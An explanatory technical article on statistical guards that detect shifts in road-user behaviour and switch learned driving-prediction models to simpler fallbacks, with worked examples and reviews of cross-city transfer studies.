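# Outlier detection as a guard that switches off learned driving and traffic models

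## What a learned model of road users assumes, and what a guard does

To plan its path, an automated vehicle needs an estimate of what the people around it will do in the next few seconds. Developers commonly get this estimate from a learned behaviour model, which they fit to recorded traffic. Such a model either predicts what road users will do or chooses the vehicle's own actions by imitating them. Traffic authorities can use related models to forecast flows and time signals. The recordings, called the model's home data, come from particular places and times. Drivers in another city may yield less often, and pedestrians may cross where hardly anyone crossed in the recordings. The model's output can then be wrong even though every part of the vehicle works as intended.

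A guard is a monitor that compares present conditions with the learned model's training data and can switch the model off. A simpler model, rule or manoeuvre, called the fallback, then takes over. Engineers call data "out of distribution" when they come from a different statistical source than the training data, though researchers disagree about the exact criterion.

### Where the behaviour model sits

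The usual driving system has three stages. Perception turns camera images and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects with their positions and recent paths. Prediction uses those paths, usually with a map, to estimate where each road user will go. Planning then picks the vehicle's own path, and a control program turns that path into steering and braking. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, trace the dominance of this modular layout back to the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a contest for driverless vehicles run by a US military research agency. They write the prediction stage as a function *f* that takes observations from the last few seconds and returns a probability distribution over what happens in the next few. The output is usually a distribution rather than a single path because the same driver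 in the same spot might do several different things.

Driving systems that handle perception, prediction and planning in separate stages lose information at each handover, and they train each stage for its own goal instead of for good driving. Some developers have therefore merged the stages. A monolithic end-to-end model maps sensor data to a planned path or control commands with no intermediate output. A hybrid keeps recognisable modules for the three stages but trains them together.

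This difference matters a good deal for a guard because a modular or hybrid system produces an explicit prediction ("this driver will probably slow down") that a monitor can compare with what the driver did. A monolithic model produces no explicit prediction. If it learned to merge by imitating people in a city where others usually make room, its parameters encode that pattern, which is visible only in how readily the model pulls out. Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit predictions among the obstacles to checking whether such a model can handle unforeseen scenarios.

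### What fitting to home data means

When a car signals to merge into a lane where another driver is approaching, that driver either yields by making room or does not. Suppose developers record 1,000 such encounters in the home city, and drivers yield in 800 of them. The simplest model has a single parameter *q*, the probability of yielding. The developers fit it by choosing the value of *q* that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, which means maximising *q*⁸⁰⁰(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰ and gives *q* = 0.8. A neural network has many more parameters and takes in the speeds, the gap and the type of vehicle, so its output varies between encounters. If the fit is good, its outputs still average about 80% over the home encounters.

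Now the operator moves the car to a new city, where 50% of drivers yield to a merging car. All figures in this example are invented. The model has not changed, so it still predicts a 0.8 probability of yielding. Suppose the planner starts a merge whenever the predicted probability is above 0.7, and brakes if the other driver holds course. The car then abandons two merges in ten at home but five in ten in the new city, each after edging towards a driver who does not intend to yield. If the model had correctly predicted 0.5, the planner would not have started any of the merges in the new city that it had to abandon.

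Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Developers usually split one large dataset into a part for training and a part for testing, so both parts come from the same source. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, identify this practice as the core of the problem, because test results do not meaningfully predict performance when conditions in use differ from those in the dataset. Their survey covers object recognition, but the same reasoning applies to models of yielding. The model in the example could score perfectly on held-out recordings from home and still be off by 30 percentage points abroad.

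### Input shift and behaviour shift

Two different changes can spoil a behaviour model, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *x* stand for the situation as the system observes it: the road layout, the speeds, the gaps, who is present. Let *y* stand for what the road user does next. The home data then have a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x)

An input shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of situations the model encounters. For example, a model fitted where motorcycles are rare may be used in a city where many of them ride between the lanes. Even if motorcyclists behave the same way in both places, the model's estimates are poor because it was fitted on so few examples of them. A behaviour shift is a change in p(y given x), the distribution of what people do in a given situation. In the merging example, the lane, speed and gap stay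 the same, but the share of drivers who yield falls from 80% to 50%.

The overall yielding rate cannot tell the two apart. Suppose that at home drivers yield 90% of the time in slow queues and 40% of the time in fast traffic, and that 80% of merges take place in slow queues. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In a second city drivers behave identically, but only 20% of merges take place in slow queues. There the overall rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. That is the same fall from 80% to 50%, and no driver's habits have changed. A model that receives traffic speed as an input would stay accurate in the second city, while the one-parameter model would fail. So whether a change counts as behaviour shift depends partly on what the system records in *x*. (In the running example the fall is a true behaviour shift, with speed and everything else in *x* held equal.)

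The distinction also determines what a guard has to measure. A monitor can detect an input shift from *x* alone, before anybody has reacted to the car. A pure behaviour shift does not change *x*, so a monitor needs outcomes to detect it, and camera images or road geometry are not enough. Outcomes are easier to obtain in behaviour prediction than in object recognition, where, as Rahman and colleagues point out, the correct answers are not available while the robot is running. If a car predicts that a driver will yield, it can check within seconds whether the driver did, at least if its sensors kept the driver in view.

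### Outliers and population shifts

An outlier is a single observation that is improbable under the home data. A person driving the wrong way down a slip road is an outlier nearly anywhere. Seeing one is a reason for caution in that moment, but it is very weak evidence that the city's drivers as a group differ from those at home, because some drivers at home go the wrong way too.

A population shift is a change in the statistics of road users as a group, and it can happen without a single outlier. In the home data, one in five drivers refused to make room, so no sensible test would flag a driver in the new city for refusing. The number of refusals is unusual, however. The home data predict about 4 in 20 encounters, and the new city produces about 10. If the home rate still held and encounters were independent, the probability of 10 or more refusals in 20 encounters would be only about 0.26%.

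Outlier detection in the literal sense, which tests one observation at a time, would thus miss the change that makes the model wrong abroad. A guard for a new country has to pool observations, which takes time. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between sporadic shifts during deployment, for which they stress safe handling, and episodic shifts, to which a model might adapt while it runs.

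### The five parts of a guard

A guard of the kind described here has five parts, and an encounter passes through them in this order.

1. Reference data: a record or summary of the home data, which tells the guard what normal looks like. In the example it is the 20% refusal rate, ideally kept separately for each type of situation so that an input shift does not pass for a behaviour shift.
2. A score: a number that the guard computes from recent observations, where a higher value means a worse fit to the home data. Here it is the number of refusals in the last 20 merging encounters.
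3. A threshold: the value of the score at which the guard raises an alarm, here 10.
4. A fallback: whatever takes over. Here it is a rule under which the planner treats every other driver as holding their present speed, so that the car merges only into gaps that stay open without anyone's help.
5. A rule for switching back: the condition under which the learned model returns, here at most 6 refusals in a fresh set of 20 encounters.

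During one merge in the new city, the car signals, and perception reports the speed and distance of a vehicle behind it in the next lane. The behaviour model returns a yielding probability of 0.8, which is above 0.7, so the planner begins to move over. The other driver does not yield. The car brakes and returns to its own lane, and the guard records a refusal. The previous 20 encounters included nine refusals. The new refusal replaces the oldest encounter in the window, in which the driver yielded, so the score rises from nine to the threshold of ten. The guard raises the alarm and disconnects the learned model from the planner. At the next merge, the car waits for a gap that needs no cooperation.

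The guard did not help with the merge that set off the alarm. The vehicle handled that merge by braking, as it had handled the nine earlier refusals. During the detection delay, the time between a shift and the alarm, the vehicle is therefore driving with a wrong model and has to rely on its ordinary collision avoidance.

Deciding when to switch the learned model back on is hard. If half of all drivers refuse, a set of 20 encounters will still contain 6 or fewer refusals about 6% of the time by chance, and the guard would then reconnect a model that is as wrong as before. New evidence also comes in more slowly while the fallback is in charge, because a car that waits for large gaps leaves fewer drivers having to choose whether to refuse.

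The underlying idea, keeping a simple, trusted controller ready to replace a complex one, long predates concerns about foreign drivers. The computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and it is usually called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about 20 years earlier. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional form in which the simple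 controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over, and presents a version that can return control to the complex one. The scheme is still used for systems with learned parts, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases run-time safety on it.

A statistical guard uses a switch like the one in Simplex, but a different test triggers it. In Sha's account, the Simplex monitor rejects a command if the resulting state might be unstable, which depends on the machine's physics. The guard instead checks whether road users resemble those in the recordings. Drivers can differ from the recorded ones when the car is in no danger, and can closely resemble them in the seconds before a crash.

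### The operational design domain

Developers already state in advance the conditions (roads, places, weather, speeds) in which they intend an automated vehicle to work. These conditions are called its operational design domain, a term from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, explains that the standard's definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

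All of those conditions can hold in two cities whose drivers behave differently. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) describes the "Pittsburgh Left", a local courtesy in which drivers at a light that has just turned green let one oncoming car turn left in front of them. A junction in Pittsburgh and one in a city without the custom could have the same lanes, lights, speed limit and weather, and so meet the same conditions, but p(y given x) would differ between them. A geographic limit helps indirectly, because a car that never leaves its home city meets mostly the people whose behaviour its model learned. That protection ends when the operator adds a second city to the permitted area, and it weakens if driving habits in the home city change.

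*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) gives a longer list of factors, which in Hawkins's summary includes traffic laws, social norms, deployment to several countries, and the expected distributions of elements such as toll booths and police stops. The draft global regulation that a United Nations working party approved in January 2026 would have manufacturers describe "other road users and traffic context" as part of the domain, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. An entry that lists only "cars, cyclists, pedestrians" would still omit how often any of them gives way.

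Hawkins also asks that the vehicle detect when its stated conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control to a human driver. The vehicle can check most of these conditions by reading an instrument. A map and a satellite position show whether the car is inside its area, and a clock and a light sensor show whether it is day. But if a developer wrote "at least 70% of drivers yield to a merging car" into the domain, the vehicle could check that condition only by counting what drivers do over repeated encounters, as the guard in the example does.

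## Measuring how far a model fitted in one place fails in another

A developer can measure the mismatch between two places before building any guard. One way is to compare what road users do in each place, such as how long they wait and which gaps in traffic they accept. Another is to fit a learned behaviour model to recordings from one place and test it on recordings from the other, which shows how much the difference in behaviour worsens that particular model's predictions. The two methods can give very different results.

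### Crossing a road in Germany and Japan

Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, applied both methods to the same pedestrians. Their data came from a virtual-reality experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo, with 60 participants in each city. Each participant physically walked or ran across a virtual two-lane road 60 times. Fifteen trials had no crossing facility, 15 had a zebra crossing, and the other 30 had virtual pedestrians crossing alongside the participant. The cars drove at a constant 30 km/h and stopped only when the participant was close to the zebra crossing. The gaps between cars were spread evenly from 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. After cleaning, 3,547 German and 3,398 Japanese trials remained.

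The experiment used the same design for the road, the cars and the mix of gaps in both cities, which kept most of p(x), the distribution of situations, fixed. The remaining differences are mainly in p(y given x), what people do in a given situation. The two are rarely this easy to separate in recordings from real streets.

The Japanese participants were more cautious. Where there was no zebra crossing, they waited a median of 12.7 seconds before stepping out, against 9.5 seconds in Germany. The median gap that people accepted when crossing alone was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but short gaps were more common in Germany. The middle half of accepted gaps ran from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds there and from 5.5 to 7.5 seconds in Japan.

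When a virtual pedestrian led the way through a risky 4-second gap, the German median fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5, although the lower quartile fell by a second. The difference between the two countries therefore depends on the situation, so a single figure for each country would be poor reference data for a guard.

The study tested 60 people per city in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to culture because the results were similar when they sampled participants from the same age range. But traffic direction could also matter. Japan drives on the left, so unless the Tokyo version mirrored the traffic, some of the extra caution could come from cars approaching on an unfamiliar side. Away from the zebra crossing, the cars never slowed down, so the experiment contains no negotiation between driver and pedestrian.

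### What the border costs the model

Zhang and colleagues then trained models, including neural networks, to predict which gap a pedestrian would accept, whether the pedestrian would use the zebra crossing, and what path they would take. The inputs were observed before the pedestrian stepped out: waiting time, walking speed, and the number and size of the gaps the pedestrian had let pass.

| Prediction | Tested in Germany: German model | Tested in Germany: Japanese model | Tested in Japan: Japanese model | Tested in Japan: German model |
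|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, mean error | 1.075 s | 1.086 s | 1.044 s | 1.054 s |
| Zebra crossing use, share correct | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path, average displacement error | 0.688 m | 0.711 m | 0.673 m | 0.950 m |

For the accepted gap, the foreign model is only about 1% worse than the local one. The reported errors, given both in seconds and as a percentage of the mean, imply that the mean accepted gap was about 5.9 seconds in Germany and 6.1 in Japan. Using a model in the other country adds little error because this difference of less than 0.2 seconds is small compared with the model's error for an individual, which is more than a second even in the country where it was fitted. The inputs probably help too, since they include how long a person has already waited, and a long wait indicates caution in either country.

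The other two predictions degrade more. The share of wrong predictions about the zebra crossing rises by more than half whether the German model is used in Japan or the Japanese model in Germany. The German model's path error in Japan is 41% above that of the local model, while the Japanese model's path error in Germany is only 3% above. Most of the German model's extra error comes from people who walked straight across without using the zebra crossing, for whom the error doubles from 0.68 to 1.38 metres.

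Part of this loss came from missing information. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the loss from using a German model in Japan fell from 29% to 9% when Zhang and colleagues added the cars' distance and speed at the moment the pedestrian stepped out. The loss also depends on the type of model. In predicting zebra crossing use, the random forest's accuracy fell from 91.6% in Germany to 82.7% in Japan, a drop about three times as large as the neural network's.

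A joint model, fitted to the recordings from both countries, recovered the loss and usually a little more. Zhang and colleagues tested it on participants whose recordings were not used to train it. Averaged over the two countries, the gap error fell from 1.082 seconds with separate national models to 1.064 with the joint one, and accuracy on the zebra crossing rose from 94.1% to 95.2%. Japanese gap predictions, however, became slightly worse. The joint model also had about twice as much training data as either national model, which may explain some of the improvement.

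Giving the joint model each pedestrian's country barely helped. With the country label, the gap error was 1.076 seconds and zebra accuracy was 94.1%, both worse than joint training without it. Only the neural network's path predictions improved, with the error falling from 0.751 to 0.720 metres. Grouping pedestrians by behaviour, regardless of country, worked better for gaps and paths, probably because individuals within each country differ far more than the national averages do.

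### Training in one city, testing in another

Simulator trials are short and simple, so most train-and-test studies use recordings from real roads. Let E(A→B) be the error of a model trained in place A and tested in place B. Comparing E(A→B) with E(B→B), the error of a model trained in B on the same test, is more informative than comparing it with E(A→A), because some places are harder for every model to predict.

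Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) built *UniTraj*, a framework that converts several driving datasets into a common form. In one experiment, they trained a prediction model called AutoBot separately on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in the nuPlan dataset. The model proposes six paths for a vehicle and gives each one a probability. Its score, brier-minFDE, is the distance in metres between the vehicle's true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones, plus (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave to that path. Lower scores are better.

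| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In each column the local model does best. The Singapore model has twice the local model's error in Pittsburgh, and Feng and colleagues point out that people drive on the left in Singapore. But the Boston model also does badly in Pittsburgh, where its score (4.1) is worse than in Singapore (3.4). Traffic keeps to the right in both American cities, and they share a national culture. A model can evidently lose much of its accuracy within one country, and a guard that came on only when a vehicle entered a new country would miss this.

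Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, compared Boston with Singapore in a different dataset, nuScenes, and found smaller losses. They measured the average displacement error of the most probable path over six seconds. In Singapore, a baseline model trained locally had an error of 4.43 metres, and the same model trained in Boston had an error of 4.82 metres, 9% higher. In Boston, the locally trained model had an error of 4.50 metres, and the one trained in Singapore had an error of 5.36 metres, 19% higher. About 39% of the dataset's scenes are from Singapore and 61% from Boston, so the Singapore model probably had less training data, which may explain some of the asymmetry.

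The baseline chooses from a fixed set of 415 candidate paths, so Manas and colleagues also recorded how high it ranked the path closest to the truth. In Boston the average rank worsened from 13.6 for the local model to 21.6 for the one trained in Singapore. They then gave the model some general traffic rules before it saw any recordings: stay on the road, stop at red lights, respect right of way, and let pedestrians cross. With these rules, the error added by moving a model between cities fell from 0.39 to 0.30 metres in Singapore and from 0.86 to 0.78 metres in Boston. Most of the added error therefore comes from things such rules do not capture.

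### Why a drop between datasets is not a measure of local habits

Performance usually drops more when the training and test recordings come from different datasets. Feng and colleagues trained the MTR model on nuScenes and tested it on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. It scored 7.38, where lower is better, against 2.13 for a model trained on the Waymo data. The gap was much smaller in the other direction. On nuScenes, the model trained on Waymo data scored 3.10, against 2.86 for one trained on nuScenes.

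Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, studied six urban intersections, one in Tianjin, China, four in the United States and one in Bulgaria. For each site they trained a model that predicts the next three seconds of movement from up to three seconds of past movement, and they tested all six models at every site. At the Tianjin intersection, the local model's average displacement error was 0.405 metres. The five foreign models' errors were 95% to 265% higher, at roughly 0.8 to 1.5 metres. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained copies of each model reduced the errors, but the worst foreign error was still 221% above the local one.

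Shao and colleagues attribute the shifts to driving habits, road structures and national cultures together. Their design cannot separate these causes, so the figures do not isolate the difference between Chinese and American driving. The Tianjin intersection has traffic lights and the four American ones do not. Many of the Tianjin speeds are therefore near zero, an input shift caused by vehicles and pedestrians waiting for green. The Bulgarian recordings come from roadside traffic cameras, whereas drones recorded the other five sites. The Bulgarian model did worst overall, and Shao and colleagues suspect that its smaller dataset and noisier tracking were to blame.

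The same confound affects datasets that instrumented cars record. Feng and colleagues list differences in format among their three main sources:

- The recorded past before each prediction lasts 5 seconds in Argoverse 2, 1 second in the Waymo data and 2 seconds in nuScenes.
- Map points are about 0.5 metres apart in the Waymo data and about 1 metre apart in nuScenes.
- Only the Waymo data give the size of each vehicle.

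They converted all three to a common history length, map spacing and set of features before running their tests, but large losses remained. They caution that this conversion may not remove differences in annotation noise.

The datasets also differ in the driving situations they contain. The share of turning vehicles in the Waymo data is about twice that in the other two datasets. Feng and colleagues also measured how hard each recording was to predict by how far a Kalman filter, a simple method that extrapolates a vehicle's past motion, missed the true final position. About 24% of the Waymo recordings fell into the easiest band, against 42% for nuScenes and 46% for Argoverse 2. A model trained mostly on easy, straight driving will do poorly on a test full of turns, regardless of which country the test data comes from.

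### When the foreign model wins

Some evidence suggests that a model fitted in one country need not lose much accuracy in another. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) used data that test vehicles from the German supplier Bosch recorded in Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California, between 2022 and 2024. Both datasets have the same map format and labelling process. They trained a prediction model called QCNet on each city separately and on both together. The figures below are average displacement errors for the closest of six predicted paths.

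| Trained on | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |
| Sunnyvale | 0.93 m | 0.43 m |
| Both | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |

The model trained in Stuttgart, Germany, made better predictions in Sunnyvale, California, than the model trained there. A guard that switched from the Stuttgart model to the local one in Sunnyvale would therefore have made the predictions worse. Training on data from both countries gave the best result in each city. Demmler and colleagues conclude that a model from one country can perform adequately in another.

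However, the Stuttgart set was larger and more evenly divided between urban and rural driving, while more of the Sunnyvale driving was on highways. Demmler and colleagues conclude that the Sunnyvale set was too small and not varied enough for QCNet to reach its best performance. The comparison is therefore between a well-trained model from Stuttgart and an under-trained one from Sunnyvale.

A large training set can hide a mismatch between datasets, as an experiment by Feng and colleagues shows. AutoBot, trained on 1.8 million Waymo samples, scored 3.73 on nuScenes, 11% worse than a model trained on nuScenes itself. When Feng and colleagues cut every training set to 30,000 samples, the gap grew to 31%. The extra data had compensated for much of the mismatch. Whether the same thing happened in Stuttgart is unknown, because Demmler and colleagues do not report a test with equal amounts of data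 from each city.

The team's other comparison also points to causes besides the country. A model trained on Argoverse 2, which contains only American cities, had an error of 1.04 metres on the full Bosch set, against 0.47 for a model trained on that set. This gap is far larger than any increase in the Stuttgart model's error in Sunnyvale. The Bosch recordings include country roads and motorways, with speeds of up to about 150 km/h, while Argoverse 2 concentrates on city centres, with speeds of up to about 70. In one example from a roundabout, which is a rare type of junction in Argoverse 2, the model trained on Argoverse had difficulty keeping its predicted paths on the road. Further training on the Bosch data removed nearly all of the extra error.

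Developers of a driving system will often have much more data from home than from a new place. Given the Stuttgart result, they should measure a model's performance in the new place before assuming that it will not work so far from home. The result is weak evidence about whether Germans and Californians drive alike.

### Designs that separate the causes

The simulator gives the tightest control, because everyone meets the same road and the same cars, but it removes most of the variety of real traffic. On real roads, the next best design uses a single fleet, with the same sensors, labelling and maps, and equal amounts of data from each city. The nuPlan test of Feng and colleagues does this. The two comparisons inside nuScenes and the Bosch set each use a single fleet but have unequal amounts of data.

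Even a single fleet meets different roads in different cities. Boston has a grid-like layout and Singapore has curved intersections, as Manas and colleagues note, and the driving side differs as well. A tester could remove the last difference by mirroring one set of recordings. For the rest, it helps to sort the test encounters into types of situation and to measure the model's error in each type separately. Let e_home(x) and e_new(x) be the model's error in situation *x* at home and in the new place. The growth in its overall error then splits into two sums over all situations:

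Σ [p_new(x) − p_home(x)] · e_home(x) + Σ p_new(x) · [e_new(x) − e_home(x)]

The first sum measures the effect of a different mix of situations, and the second measures the effect of the model doing worse in the same situation.

An invented example has two situations, slow queues and fast traffic. In the home city, the model's error is 0.5 metres in queues and 1.5 metres in fast traffic, and 80% of encounters are in queues, so the average error is 0.7 metres. In the new city, only 20% are in queues, and the errors are 0.7 and 1.7 metres, so the average is 1.5 metres, an increase of 0.8. If the model had kept its home accuracy in each situation, the new mix alone would have raised the average to 1.3 metres. Input shift therefore accounts for 0.6 metres of the increase, and the change within situations accounts for the other 0.2. If two different fleets made the recordings, that 0.2 would also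 include the effects of differences in sensors and labelling.

The method only works for situations that occur in both places. If the home data contain no roundabouts, for example, there is no home error on roundabouts to compare with. The second sum also includes any error added because people in the new place are less predictable, which would affect a model fitted there too. Testing in a second city in the home country is a useful control, because it shows how large a drop in performance to expect without crossing a border. The results from Boston and Pittsburgh suggest that this drop can be large.

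An error measure can also hide a behaviour shift. In the merging example from the previous section, the model predicts that another driver will yield with probability 0.8, while the true rate falls from 80% at home to 50% abroad. Suppose the model proposes two paths, one in which the driver yields and one in which the driver holds speed. One of them will be close to what the driver actually does. A measure that counts only the closest path, like the one in the Stuttgart table, would therefore stay the same even though the planner now abandons far more merges.

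The penalty term in Feng and colleagues' score responds only weakly to the change of city. Its average is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 in the home city and 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34 in the new one. This rise of 0.18 would be hard to notice among scores that run from about 2 to 7. Vehicles going straight dilute it further, since they make up 54% to 68% of the recordings in the three datasets. A developer who cares about yielding should select the encounters in which somebody had to yield and compare the predicted probability with the observed frequency.

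### Predicting the loss in advance

Training and testing a model for every pair of places takes a lot of computation. The simplest shortcut is to compare surface statistics such as speeds and traffic density, as Shao and colleagues did for their intersections. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* that such statistics do not inherently capture patterns of interaction or social norms, and they propose a learned alternative.

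Westny and colleagues train one neural network on all the datasets together. For each road user, the network condenses the recorded past movement, and the map where there is one, into 32 numbers. It learns to reconstruct the past movement and predict the future movement from these numbers alone, which pushes the network to keep whatever matters for prediction. Each dataset then becomes a cloud of points, which they summarise by its mean and spread. They compare two clouds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

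This measure depends on direction, as transfer between datasets does. For two bell curves with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.65 when the wide curve approximates the narrow one and 2.90 when the narrow curve approximates the wide one. Likewise, a model trained on varied traffic usually works better in a uniform place than a model trained on uniform traffic works in a varied one, which is consistent with the unequal losses between the Waymo data and nuScenes.

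Westny and colleagues applied the method to 24 datasets, or 552 ordered pairs, and report that the divergence correlates strongly with how well a prediction model transfers. Datasets that lie close together in their map of the results do not always share a country or sensor type. INTERACTION, which comes mainly from drones and covers the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, lies near the Waymo data, which cars recorded in the United States.

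Somebody planning a guard could use such a score to choose the best existing dataset as a starting point for a new city and to estimate roughly how large a loss to expect. The score is less suited to isolating local habits, because differences in sensors and maps can also affect the 32 numbers. After training, the network also computes these numbers from past movement alone. Two cities where drivers approach a merge identically but then yield at different rates would therefore get nearly the same numbers, except where earlier yielding shows in the recorded past.

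The method also needs recorded paths from the new place. The 24 datasets come from eight countries, mainly the United States, Germany and China, and none comes from Africa, South America or South Asia. A developer entering those regions would have to record paths there first.

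## Deciding which road users count as out of distribution

A train-and-test comparison gives a developer one overall loss for a city, but a guard in a moving car needs a rule for deciding whether the home data cover the road users the car meets. There is no standard rule. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers often leave their definition of out-of-distribution data implicit and that it varies between applications.

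### Four criteria and two road users

Two cases show how much the choice matters. The first is an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled motor taxi common in South Asia. Suppose the home data contain no auto-rickshaws, but this one keeps to its lane at a steady speed, so a model that treats it as a slow car predicts its path well. The second is an ordinary car whose driver does not yield to a merging vehicle. As in the earlier example, 20% of drivers refuse to yield at home and 50% in the new city.

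Data could count as out of distribution under any of these criteria:

1. Improbable input: the observed situation *x* has a low probability under the home data.
2. Distinguishable samples: a statistical test can tell a batch of local recordings from a batch of home recordings.
3. Model error: the learned model's average error exceeds a limit.
4. Harm to the system: the vehicle as a whole drives worse than it should.

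| Criterion | Auto-rickshaw | One driver refuses | Half of all drivers refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable input | Out | In | In |
| Distinguishable samples | Out, if rickshaws are common | Too little data | Out, if the recordings include outcomes |
| Model error | In | Too little data | Out |
| Harm to the system | In | Depends on the gap | Depends on the planner |

A guard can look for improbable inputs by measuring how far an observation lies from the home recordings, or by fitting a probability model to those recordings. The rickshaw stands out if *x* includes a camera image or a vehicle type. If *x* holds only positions, speeds and sizes, the rickshaw may look like a small, slow car. The refusing driver never stands out, because everything before the refusal was ordinary and the refusal belongs to *y*. Sinha and colleagues note that such methods generally work only for input shift.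 In this example, the methods flag the harmless rickshaw and miss the change that spoils the merges.

To apply the second criterion, a developer can train a classifier to tell home recordings from local ones. If it does clearly better than chance on recordings it has not seen, the samples differ. Sinha and colleagues summarise classic theory that links a model's loss in a new place to how well a classifier can separate the two sets of data. But a classifier may separate two cities by their street signs, which need not affect predictions of yielding. With enough data, it will also find differences too small to matter. For example, after about 14,400 encounters, a local yielding rate of 79% lies three standard deviations below a home rate of 80%.

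A check on model error correctly does not flag the rickshaw. For yielding, the squared penalty from the previous section averages 0.16 at home and 0.34 in the new city. The limit has to apply to this average, because a limit on single encounters would raise an alarm for one in five drivers at home.

Some of the 0.34 error is unavoidable. Drivers in the new city are harder to predict, so even a model that correctly predicted 0.5 there would have an error of 0.25 in every encounter. Only the remaining 0.09 comes from using the wrong model. A guard based on raw error alone would therefore switch off good models where drivers are unpredictable. Comparing the predicted probability with the observed frequency avoids this.

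### The case for judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue for the fourth criterion. They start from two meanings of "out of distribution". In the first, the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, and the model's average performance changes. In the second, a particular model is unreliable on a particular input. The second can occur without the first, because a model can fail on a rare input that had too few examples in the training data.

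Neither meaning of "out of distribution" determines whether the robot is in danger. A learned model is one part of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the same error can be harmless or disastrous depending on how the rest of the loop responds. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose vision system misses objects it was not trained on. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. They conclude that a monitor should estimate how an error spreads through the decision-making system, and that engineers should design the monitor together with the planner and the fallback.

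A robot may tolerate sporadic errors, but a shift such as nightfall degrades one prediction after another, so Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive missed detections would cause a failure. They also point out that a robot can cause a shift itself. If engineers collect data with a slow, cautious drone and then fly it aggressively, people and other machines will react in ways the data do not contain. A car has the same problem, even in the area where its data were recorded, if it merges more assertively than the drivers in those recordings.

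In the merging example, the planner that relies on the learned model abandons two merges in ten at home and five in ten in the new city. A planner that enters only gaps that stay open without anyone making room abandons almost none in either place. Under the fourth criterion, the new city is therefore out of distribution for the first planner, whose performance clearly declines there, but not for the second. This makes it hard to keep a fixed list of approved cities, but it gives safety engineers the information they need.

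Sinha and colleagues set out research problems and report no experiments. They describe many early methods for monitoring robots as heuristic, or as impossible to verify under a distribution shift. The main practical difficulty is that serious harm is rare and comes late. A guard that responded only to collisions would be useless, so it has to count milder events, such as abandoned merges and hard braking, or estimate how badly each drive went. Farid and colleagues turned the second approach into a statistical test.

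It makes sense to define out-of-distribution road users by the harm they cause to the system, and to use the model's error in encounters that affect the planner as the everyday measurement. For the same reason, a monitor is better graded by the errors it catches than by the strange objects it flags. Tests of the input are still useful as an early warning because they can be run before the outcome is known.

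### From one refusal to a population

A refusal is only 2.5 times as probable in the new city as at home, which is why the guard has to pool encounters.

If encounters are independent and the home rate holds, the number of refusals in *n* encounters follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* refusals is

C(n, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* drivers refuse. For ten encounters, adding up the terms from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10 gives about 0.03. Five or more refusals in ten would thus occur about once in every 30 batches at home. That is suspicious, but a car that merges all day would see it often without any shift.

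Forty encounters with the same proportion of refusals are much stronger evidence. The home rate predicts 40 × 0.2 = 8 refusals, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.5. Twenty refusals lie about 4.7 standard deviations above the expected eight. The exact binomial probability of 20 or more is about 1 in 46,000. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives about one in a million, which shows how unreliable it is this far from the mean.)

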